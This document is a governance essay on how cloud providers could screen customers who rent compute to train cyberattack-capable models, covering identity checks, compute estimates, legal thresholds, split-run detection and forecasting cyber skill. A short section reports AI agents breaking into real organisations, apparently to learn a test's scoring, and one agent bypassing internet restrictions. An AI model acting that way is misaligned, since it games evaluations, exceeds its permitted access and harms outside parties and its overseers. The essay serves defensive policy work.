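Flags about identity are the easiest to resolve, because a genuine company can usually produce another document. Concealment deserves more weight if it persists after the provider has offered to keep the answer confidential. Flags about purpose are the least reliable, since even a minimally prepared attacker will order an amount of computing that fits the cover story. Interconnected proposed an automatic report whenever an unknown new customer starts using AI computing. Because attackers are rare among new customers, nearly all of those reports would concern honest companies.

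Nor is it safe to ignore flags: the Bureau of Industry and Security warns exporters not to "self-blind" to avoid licence requirements.

### What banks have found

Banks have made checks like these for decades. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial companies spent $40.7 billion on compliance in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. It is harder to say how much wrongdoing the checks find, but the available figures are not encouraging. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011) that authorities seize or freeze well under 1 per cent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 US banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) and found that investigators followed up on a median of about 4 per cent of the banks' suspicious-activity reports.

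Both figures probably understate the benefit. The amount seized doesn't account for criminals who stayed away from banks. Banks pay for the reports, so their trade group has reason to stress how few of them anyone uses. Investigators can also search old reports without contacting the bank that wrote them. Still, it would be optimistic to expect a cloud provider's first attempt to do better.

Customers could split training runs to stay below a published computing threshold, much as bank customers split transactions to avoid being reported. US regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and banks mostly ignored them, according to Egan and Heim. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, and so did evasion. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers began to split larger sums across days and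 accounts, a practice called structuring.

There are several respects in which a cloud provider is worse placed than a bank:

- A bank sees the thing it is looking for. Money laundering consists of transactions, and the bank has the amount, the sender and the recipient of each one. A cloud provider sees how much computing a customer used, but a model's skill at cyberattacks doesn't appear on the bill.
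- Banks have many confirmed cases to learn from. Providers have very few, if any, in which a customer trained a model for attacks on rented hardware.
- A bank can freeze money that is still in the account. Once the weights have left, the provider has nothing to freeze.
- Governments have built institutions around the banks' reports. Egan and Heim count 166 national financial intelligence units that exchange information, and no comparable network exists for computing.

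A customer refused by a cloud provider has fewer alternatives than one refused by a bank. In 2023 Interconnected counted more than 4,000 banks in the United States but only a handful of cloud companies that mattered for AI, many of them already used to strict rules because banks are among their customers. That count left out Chinese providers, which a refused customer could also use.

### How AI developers vet security professionals

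In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began running customer checks aimed specifically at cyberattacks. Both companies' models refused or blocked many security requests, which hindered professional network defenders. The companies therefore loosened the restrictions for users who could show who they were and what they did.

*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a programme in which users who verify their identity get models that refuse fewer security requests. Users who also authenticate themselves as defenders can ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained specifically for security work and at first limited to vetted companies and researchers. OpenAI started the programme as a pilot in February and by April was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

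Anthropic's Project Glasswing launched in April with about 50 participants and admitted 150 more organisations in June, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to expand a separate programme that is open to applications.

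Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and is only for organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access covers testing systems such as power grids and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for this tier.

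Anthropic's evidence requirements for Red Team Access are much more specific than anything in the 2023 proposals. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw, as long as it is in the firm's own name. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Applicants must also attest to security measures, including background checks on staff.

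A cloud provider could adopt much of this immediately. The evidence is easy for a genuine testing firm to produce and hard to fake, because an impostor would need an accreditation body or a real client to join in the deception. A provider could also ask whether a government could compel the customer to hand over what it has, and whether the customer mainly serves military, intelligence or police agencies, which might turn the model to other uses. Anthropic listed both concerns as reasons for refusal in an earlier version of the page.

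Besides this vetting, Anthropic keeps the model on servers that it or its partners control, generally requires users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and can withdraw access at any time. If it approves the wrong firm, it has a chance to notice and correct the mistake. A provider that rents out hardware for training loses that chance when the customer downloads the weights. OpenAI acknowledges a milder version of this problem, saying that it may have less information about who customers are and what they want when they reach its models through another company's platform.

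A firm approved for Red Team Access may use the model only on its own systems until Anthropic separately approves its work for clients. For client work, the firm's own staff must operate the model and give the client only finished results. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model their own instructions. A company that trains its own penetration-testing model and sells access to it would be offering this kind of product without needing another developer's approval.

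OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published how often their checks admit attackers or turn away honest applicants, so a provider that adopts the method can't yet know how well it works.

### Harmless intentions and harmful runs

An incident in July 2026 suggests that a provider should stay cautious even when a customer is a respected company with a legitimate purpose. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which are models that act on their own through software tools, could carry out cyberattacks. Agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

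Anthropic disclosed the same month that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A less serious incident occurred during training in September. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped the run after an agent got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

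Neither company had meant to attack anyone, and both would have given satisfactory answers to every question about identity, ownership and purpose. Outsiders were still harmed before any customer misused a model or any thief copied its weights. These were some of the most capable models that existed, so a smaller model may well pose less of this risk. But if a customer uses reinforcement learning to train a penetration-testing model, the model will practise attacks from the provider's network throughout the run.

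At intake, the provider should therefore also ask what the model can reach outside the cluster while it trains and who is watching it, a question missing from Egan and Heim's list. The provider partly controls this answer, unlike most of the others, because it runs the network. It can block outgoing connections by default and open only those the customer needs.

### The check applied to the example

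In the example, the provider can confirm the new company's registration, directors and declared owners as far as the home country's records allow, and check all the names against the sanctions lists. It should ask where the $1.8 million comes from, since few new testing firms earn that much from clients. The money probably comes from an investor, whom the provider can then check too.

If the company registered less than a year ago, it would not be eligible for Anthropic's route for smaller testing firms, but it could still qualify through an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. If it has neither, the provider can look at the founders, who may have certificates, published research and former clients willing to vouch for them. It would be ordinary for two or three experienced testers to start their own firm. If nobody at the company has ever worked in security, the provider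 should ask who will use the model.

Suppose that everything checks out. The provider has then found a real company with a plausible plan and no known link to attackers. It has also learned something about potential capability, because the customer has said outright that it wants a model that can break into computers. An honest answer about purpose makes this run more worrying in that respect than an order for a chatbot would be. Several things remain unknown:

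- how good at attacks the finished model will be, and how much better than the open-weight model that anyone can already download
- whether the declared owners really control the company, and what they have promised their investor
- whether the company will test only systems whose owners have agreed to it
- whether it has rented more chips from another provider, or will let someone else use these
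- who will hold the weights a year after the rental ends

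## Measuring the size of the run

The provider in the example can verify how much computing the new company has ordered, though not what the company will do with its model. A provider can estimate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, from its own records better than it can estimate any other property of the run. Several laws also impose extra duties on some developers based on training compute. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

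### Two ways to estimate it

One method starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip could perform if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

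The other method starts from the training plan:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training a language model takes per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the same factor. EU guidance lets developers estimate their compute by either method, according to *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner.

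In the example, the company wants 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. (The data-centre company Introl gives 989.5 trillion for the H200 in Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, and the H200 has the same processor with more memory.) At 40 per cent utilisation:

1,024 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP

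That is about 1 per cent of 10^26, the highest threshold in current AI laws. The same chips would take almost eight years to reach 10^26 and a little over nine months to reach 10^25.

### What the provider knows and what it has to ask

The provider's billing records already show the number of chips, their type and the hours of use. Heim and colleagues consider these records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Utilisation is less certain. Some providers measure how busy the chips are, but others have to assume a figure. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, so 40 per cent is a reasonable guess for pre-training. That figure may be much too high for reinforcement learning, in which chips spend a lot of time generating attempts and waiting for the slowest attempts to finish. At 10 per cent utilisation,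 the estimate for the example falls to 2.6 × 10^23 operations.

The provider may also get the peak speed wrong, because it doesn't normally know which number format a customer has chosen. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use for much of their training. If the company in the example trained in 8-bit at the same utilisation, the estimate would double to 2.1 × 10^24. Specialists' figures can also differ on this point. Heim and colleagues say that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. At 989 trillion operations per second, that many chips would perform nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 would be enough for 10^26.

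For an ordinary pre-training run, the hardware estimate is probably right to within a factor of about two. That is accurate enough for the example, because even at 100 per cent utilisation, which nobody achieves, the chips would perform less than 3 per cent of 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision. The estimate also covers everything the customer does with the chips, including experiments and failed runs, so Heim and colleagues treat a customer's total as an upper bound on any single job.

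The provider has to ask the customer for the inputs to the second formula, since it doesn't normally look at the customer's code, data or training settings. Even an honest customer can supply the wrong number. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so putting the larger number into the formula would give about 18 times the actual compute. If the run uses the same data twice, the tokens count twice. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate the text it learns from, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A plan that lists only the original dataset leaves out that compute.

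A provider learns most by comparing the two estimates. In the example, 1.05 × 10^24 operations are enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 2.5 trillion tokens. Suppose the company says it will fine-tune the model on 10 billion tokens of security material. That takes about 4.2 × 10^21 operations, or roughly three hours on this cluster, but the company has ordered 30 days. It may be planning reinforcement learning or a long series of experiments, both of which are legitimate. The provider should ask which it is, because it will learn more about the model from the answer than from the company's first description.

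### Thresholds for developers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This total includes the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The model's developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks", protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

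The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), as reproduced by PPC Land (2025), state that a developer should estimate its compute before the large pre-training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to cross the threshold. If the estimate is lower, the developer should keep monitoring its total. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold lacks high-impact capabilities, but the Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason to exempt the model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. But the Act's category of general-purpose models excludes those that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, so a model that could only write exploits might fall outside these rules however much compute it took.

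California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their approach to catastrophic risks, which include some cyberattacks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

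None of these laws requires a cloud provider to measure anything. They still help providers, because a customer that plans to cross a threshold should already have estimated the run's compute, and the provider can ask for that estimate. The provider's own figure may also be one of the few ways to check the customer's. Ansari points out that the EU, and the US under the revoked Executive Order 14110, relied on self-reported compute without an independent technical way to verify it.

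The US chip rule of November 2026 uses TPP instead, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The result is the same in 8-bit because the speed doubles when the number of bits halves. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes a US quota that equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which also works out to about 15,800 per chip.

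About 760 H100s would therefore reach the rule's limit of 12 million, and the order in the example exceeds it. TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental makes no difference. The limit matters only if the customer is headquartered in a restricted location.

| Test | Limit | The example |
|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of high-impact capabilities | 10^25 FLOP | 1.05 × 10^24 for this run; 7.35 × 10^24 with the starting model |
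| California and New York | 10^26 operations | The same totals, or about 1 and 7 per cent of the limit |
| EU guideline for modified models | One-third of the starting model's compute, or 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^24, or one-sixth |
| US chip rule, for restricted customers only | 12 million TPP | 16.2 million TPP |

### Compute already spent on the starting model

The company in the example is starting from an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The second formula gives about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for that original training, and the new run brings the total to 7.35 × 10^24. About six-sevenths of the computing behind the finished model will have happened before the company contacted the provider, probably on somebody else's machines.

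Laws differ on whether to count this extra training. California's definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an existing model, which appears to put the example at 7.35 × 10^24. Under the EU guidelines, the answer depends on who does the extra training. If the original developer does it, or pays someone else to do it, it adds to the same model's total. An outside company becomes the developer of a modified model only if it has changed the model significantly, which the Commission assumes when the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27* by the law firm Freshfields.

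The example falls below that line, at one-sixth. The company would cross the line if it kept the chips for a little over 60 days, and would almost exactly reach it by training in 8-bit for 30 days. A provider with only its billing records therefore could not be sure whether the run would cross the line.

Freshfields says that if an outside company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, it should use a threshold of a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The run in the example is over 30 times larger than the second threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^22. Whether the same 30 days of training makes the company responsible for the model could therefore depend on whether the original developer published its token count.

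A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). But if the starting model already carried systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for such models, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The one-third test is a sensible way to decide who should do the paperwork, and it spares small companies that adapt someone else's model. It is a poor test for attack capability because it allows more new compute as the starting model gets larger. If a developer spent 6 × 10^25 FLOP on an open-weight model, an outside company could add nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP without crossing the threshold. A cloud provider should record both the compute of the new run and the total including the starting model. The provider can't tell from either number how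 good the model will be at cyberattacks, but the new run's compute alone would make the project in this example look much smaller than it is.

### Runs divided among accounts or providers

The estimates so far assume that the provider can see the whole run, but a run may be split across accounts or providers. A company may have several accounts because its teams have separate budgets, and it may rent from two providers because neither has enough chips. It may also divide a run to stay below a threshold. A provider can deal with multiple accounts fairly simply by adding up the usage of all accounts with the same owner. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the speed at which a customer computes as well as its total. A customer that uses a very large cluster for a week may never reach 10^26 operations at one provider, but its speed shows that it could be doing part of a run that reaches that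 total.

Seferis and Fist have developed the most detailed method for detecting divided runs. They call dividing a run "compute structuring", by analogy with bank customers who split up their transactions. The method first classifies each job as training, potentially training or neither, based on its total operations, its speed and how much data its machines can exchange. It then combines a customer's jobs that could belong to the same run and checks whether their joint total or speed is high enough to justify an inspection. If the legal threshold is 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest screening individual jobs from about 10^24, so that parts of a larger run aren't overlooked. The example run would only just exceed that level.

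The paper's main argument is that a customer can add activity to disguise a job but can't reduce the computing that the training needs. The paper assumes that developers want to finish a model within about 18 months. It would count the method as a success even if evasion were still possible, as long as it took three years or more, by which time other models would have overtaken the result.

Seferis and Fist argue for how detection should work, but they did not test the method on real providers' records. Their argument also depends on favourable assumptions, namely that fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs, that these providers know who their customers are, and that they will report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such reporting exists only in part, and they consider the main obstacle political. They also accept many false alarms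 because so few companies can afford the largest runs. That is reasonable at 10^26, but a run like the one in the example costs about $1.8 million, which many more companies can afford, and many more providers have a thousand chips to rent. A provider that inspected every job of that size would mostly inspect ordinary businesses.

Decentralised training could weaken the method further. The machines in a normal training run exchange so much data that developers put them in one place with very fast connections, and this traffic helps to show which machines are working together. Decentralised training uses machines in several places that exchange data less often. In the experiments that Seferis and Fist discuss, researchers cut communication by a factor of about 500, but with only four sites of eight accelerators each and models of up to 1 billion parameters. Seferis and Fist argue that the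 remaining traffic would still be noticeable in a frontier-scale run, but concede that their method fails if the sites need to exchange almost no data.

The technique has moved beyond those experiments. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents. That is far smaller than a frontier model, so it doesn't refute Seferis and Fist, but the trend is unfavourable. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could eventually carry out a large run together. They conclude that inspectors worried about well-resourced governments may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

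### Auditing compute per customer

A single provider cannot add up what a customer rents from other providers, so some researchers want an outside body to do it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes "compute provisioning audits". The cloud provider would calculate each customer's total with the hardware formula, using allocation logs, billing records and any measurements of utilisation or power. Without measurements, it would apply a default utilisation. It would check the sum of a customer's jobs against the chip-hours billed, then report the totals twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited auditors.

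Avellar and Grunewald are thinking particularly of foreign cloud providers that buy US chips. The United States could, for example, sell them chips on condition that no customer receives more than a set amount of compute. Avellar and Grunewald think the audits could start within about a year, because the providers already hold most of the data. They rate the likely effectiveness as medium. The audits would probably need a system for providers to share information, and neither that system nor the accredited auditors exist yet.

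For a provider worried about cyberattacks, the timetable is a serious weakness, because the company in the example could finish its run and download the weights months before anyone saw the report. The audits would be more useful for noticing that a customer has accumulated a large amount of computing power across many rentals, which reviewing each order separately would miss.

Chips that securely count their own operations would make such audits more accurate. H100s already have counters, but Ansari notes that Nvidia designed them to find faults, and that a customer might be able to tamper with them. He cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips were in use.

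Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter form of accounting, in which the data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors verify the entries, for example by rerunning part of a declared job. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, so a large data centre could leave many chip-hours unexplained and still rule out a run of that size. To rule out a second run like the one in the example, it would have to account for all but about 740,000 H100-hours.

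## Predicting cyberattack skill from the training plan

The provider in the example can measure how large the run is, but it needs other information to judge what the run will produce. Most of that information is in the customer's training plan, which describes what the model will learn from and how. Although the provider often can't verify the plan, a reviewer can learn more about the model's likely cyberattack skill from it than from the number of operations in the run.

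### What to ask for

The table ranks the items by how much each is likely to help a reviewer predict the finished model's skill at cyberattacks. The order is a judgement based on the studies discussed below, and nobody appears to have tested such a list on real training plans.

| Rank | Item | What to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting model | Its exact name and version, and its published results on cyber tests | Most of the finished model's ability usually comes from it |
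| 2 | Reinforcement-learning tasks | What the model practises, and what earns a reward | Training strengthens whatever earns the reward |
| 3 | Training data | How much concerns security, and whether a stronger model produced it | A small model can learn from a stronger one's successes |
| 4 | Planned tests | Which tests, at what stages, and what score the customer hopes for | A target score is the customer's own forecast |
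| 5 | Tools | What software the model can use during training and afterwards | Tools raise performance, but anyone with the weights can add more later |

If the customer is pre-training from scratch, the reviewer has no starting model to look up and has to rely more on the size of the run and on how good the customer expects the model to be at programming.

### Compute as a predictor

One reasonable argument for judging a run by its size is that models trained with more computing power tend to be better at most things. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, tested three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 on 323 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program or crack a code to retrieve hidden text. Before any security training, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 13.3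 per cent of the exercises, the 14-billion model 20.1 per cent, and the 32-billion model 22.0 per cent. After all three received the same extra training, the largest improved by 9.9 percentage points and the other two by 5.6 each.

General ability and cyber skill also rose together in Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. On Anthropic's own index of general capability, the model was about five months ahead, at 5.8 points above a trend that rises 13.6 points a year.

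Programming skill and exploit skill are much less closely related among the strongest models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, compares the company's new open-weight models, Pro and Flash, with its previous model and three leading closed ones. The two new models and the three closed ones all scored between 67.9 and 74.0 per cent on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks. The same five models ranged from 25.3 to 78.5 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in a web browser's code into a working attack. Xiaomi's previous model was weak on both tests. Strong programming may well be necessary for developing exploits, but a reviewer could not have predicted these five models' exploit scores from their programming scores.

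Training compute would not have helped either. Xiaomi pre-trained Pro on 30 trillion tokens, and the model uses 42 billion parameters for each token. By the formula in the previous section, that took about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The project in the example reaches almost the same total, 7.35 × 10^24, once the starting model is included. Yet Pro comes close to the best closed models at programming, while the company's starting model could be an older one that its developer trained with weaker methods. Pro's pre-training also falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25. (Xiaomi doesn't give the token count for a later stage, so the full total is somewhat higher.)

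These results support the advice of Feldgoise and Dohmen to judge a model's size and its potential capabilities separately.

### Cheap training on small models

The strongest evidence against relying on compute comes from small models that improved after very little training. For CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues had two stronger open-weight models attempt 658 exercises from a public teaching archive. They kept 486 records of successful attempts, each showing every command and its result, and trained Qwen3 models to imitate them. After this training, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 31.9 per cent of the test exercises, up from 22.0 per cent.

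No record was longer than 32,768 tokens, and the training went through the set twice. That puts an upper limit on the compute:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (486 × 32,768 × 2) ≈ 6 × 10^18 FLOP

A single H100 could do this in just over four hours at 40 per cent utilisation. The figure excludes the compute that the stronger models used to produce the records.

A related project by the same group, *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used no working exercises. The researchers collected 6,188 public write-ups in which competition players explain how they solved an exercise. One copy of a language model played the hacker. Another copy, which could see the write-up, played the computer under attack and invented its replies. Training on 9,464 of these made-up sessions raised the same Qwen3 model's score to 33.4 per cent.

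| Model | Security training | Compute for that training | Exercises solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 486 CTF-Dojo records | At most 6 × 10^18 FLOP | 22.0% to 31.9% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 9,464 Cyber-Zero sessions | At most 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 22.0% to 33.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 9,464 Cyber-Zero sessions | At most 3 × 10^19 FLOP | 13.3% to 23.2% |

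After the Cyber-Zero training, the 8-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the model four times its size that had not received this training. A provider that screened only jobs above 10^24 operations, as Seferis and Fist suggest for finding divided runs, would not notice any of this training.

But these models improved from a low base. On Cybench, a set of exercises from professional competitions that both studies used, the 32-billion-parameter model went from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent, or from about two to seven of the 40 exercises. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview solves essentially all the Cybench exercises that a model can solve. Competition exercises are also much simpler than attacks on real networks, since each exercise has a solution and nobody is defending the system. The 2025 studies show that a little training can make a weak model noticeably better at hacking exercises,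 but not that it can produce a model anywhere near the frontier.

Some training achieves even less. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a 7-billion-parameter coding model to recognise vulnerable code. Accuracy rose from 52.3 to 54.5 per cent when the model learned from worked examples, then to 56.7 per cent with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Without the worked examples, reinforcement learning barely increased the model's reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that already succeeds occasionally, so it does little for a model that almost always fails at the start.

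### What earns the reward

Reinforcement learning suits some security tasks very well because a computer can check the result. In Xiaomi's security training, the model received a program's source code, a working copy of the program and a description of a known flaw. It had to find an input that triggered the flaw and crashed the program. Grading software then checked that the crash was the right type and occurred in the right part of the code. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, tens of thousands of suitable flaws are available from OSS-Fuzz, a public project that searches open-source software for bugs.

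Only 4 per cent of the reinforcement-learning tasks concerned security. Most of the rest (68 per cent) involved programming. The whole reinforcement-learning stage cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller model, Flash. The table compares both with Xiaomi's previous model and with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI.

| Test | Previous model | Flash | Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
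| CyberGym (trigger a known flaw) | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | not given |
| SEC Bench Pro (trigger a complex flaw) | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitGym (turn a flaw into a working exploit) | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |
| ExploitBench (progress towards an exploit) | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |

Both new models did best on CyberGym, the test most like their training. Flash, the smaller model, slightly outscored Pro on that test but scored only a third as high as Pro on ExploitGym, where the model has to take control of the program. Practice at crashing programs seems to carry over only partly to taking control of them, and less so in the smaller model, so a reviewer should ask exactly what the customer will reward.

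Xiaomi ran these tests itself, after correcting what it considered flaws in CyberGym, so its CyberGym scores may not be comparable with other developers'. Security training also can't explain all of the gains over the previous model. On DeepSWE, the previous model scored 19.0 per cent, while Pro scored 58.4 per cent before reinforcement learning and 72.6 per cent after it. Most of the improvement in programming therefore came before the stage that included the security tasks, and the same may be true of cyber skill.

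Customers can increasingly do this kind of training with tools that others have developed. Xiaomi has published training software and some of its practice environments, and Zhuo and colleagues say they will release their own code. A customer's lack of original research in the field is therefore weak evidence that its plan will fail.

### Whether cyber skill can be separated from coding skill

Searching the training data for security material could miss dangerous runs, because models may learn to attack computers from more general training. Claude Mythos Preview is the main evidence for this. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's cyber capabilities to "its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills".

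This is plausible because the skills overlap so much. Debugging a program and finding a way to break it both require working out how it behaves when something unexpected happens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thought GPT-5.5's results suggested that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. However, the explanation for Mythos Preview is Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. Any large collection of public code also includes security fixes and discussions of old flaws, so a model can learn about security without anyone intending to teach it.

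There is some evidence that a model can be good at software engineering without being equally good at hacking. Zhuo and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had fine-tuned for software engineering. The models solved 0 and 12.7 per cent of the hacking exercises, whereas general coding models of the same sizes solved 10.8 and 23.2 per cent. The narrow training may have left them unable to cope with an unfamiliar test format. After Cyber-Zero training they reached 16.7 and 26.3 per cent, so most of the ability seems to have been recoverable.

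The provider also needs to ask separately about finding flaws and exploiting them. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in developing exploits, but was less sure that it was an advance in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily tested software tool, tried Mythos Preview on their code, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

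A customer can produce a model capable of cyberattacks in two ways. One is to give a modest model specialised security training, which a reviewer may be able to spot in the training plan. The other is to build a model that excels at general programming, and the plan for that may not mention security at all. A search for security data would miss the second kind of run, which has produced some of the most capable models. But a reviewer can't treat every plan to improve a coding model as suspicious, because much of the industry is trying to do this. A more workable approach is to ask how good the customer expects the model to be at long programming tasks, and to require cyber tests of any model expected to come close to the frontier.

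### How developers forecast ability before training

A customer that is about to spend millions of dollars on training has usually tried to predict the result. For pre-training, developers use scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's average prediction error, or loss, to the computing used to train it. A common form is:

loss ≈ E + A ÷ C^α

C is the training compute, and E is the error that no amount of compute would remove. The developer estimates A and α by training several small models. If α is 0.05, for example, using ten times as much compute removes about 11 per cent of the error above E. These forecasts can be very accurate. OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute.

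The loss only measures how well a model predicts text, though, and using it to predict a particular skill is much less reliable. In a 2025 review of published results, Lourie, Hu and Cho found that performance on specific tasks followed a predictable straight-line trend in only 39 per cent of cases.

Cyberattacks are especially hard to forecast this way because they involve long chains of steps. AISI's test The Last Ones, for example, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. If a model succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time and must get every step right in a row, it will complete the attack about 3 per cent of the time (0.9^32). At 99 per cent per step, it will do so 72 per cent of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and depend on one another, and a model can sometimes recover from a mistake. But the arithmetic shows how steady improvement at each step can look like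 a sudden jump in overall success, and why zero scores from small models are of little use for predicting when a larger one will succeed.

Forecasters can also extend trends over time. AISI estimates how long a cyber task would take a human expert and tracks the longest tasks that AI models can complete reliably. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were ahead of earlier projections. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, so a forecast based on the first estimate would have been too low by a factor of about two.

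Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. A provider relying on the trend would have underestimated both models.

For fine-tuning, the customer can train on part of the data first and see how quickly the scores rise. In the CTF-Dojo study, the largest model's score rose almost in a straight line as the number of records grew from zero to 486. But it would be a mistake to extend that line very far. At the same rate, the 9,464 sessions in Cyber-Zero would have taken the model's score above 200 per cent. In fact it scored 1.5 points more than with 486 records. (The sessions were also of a different kind, so this isn't a pure test of quantity.)

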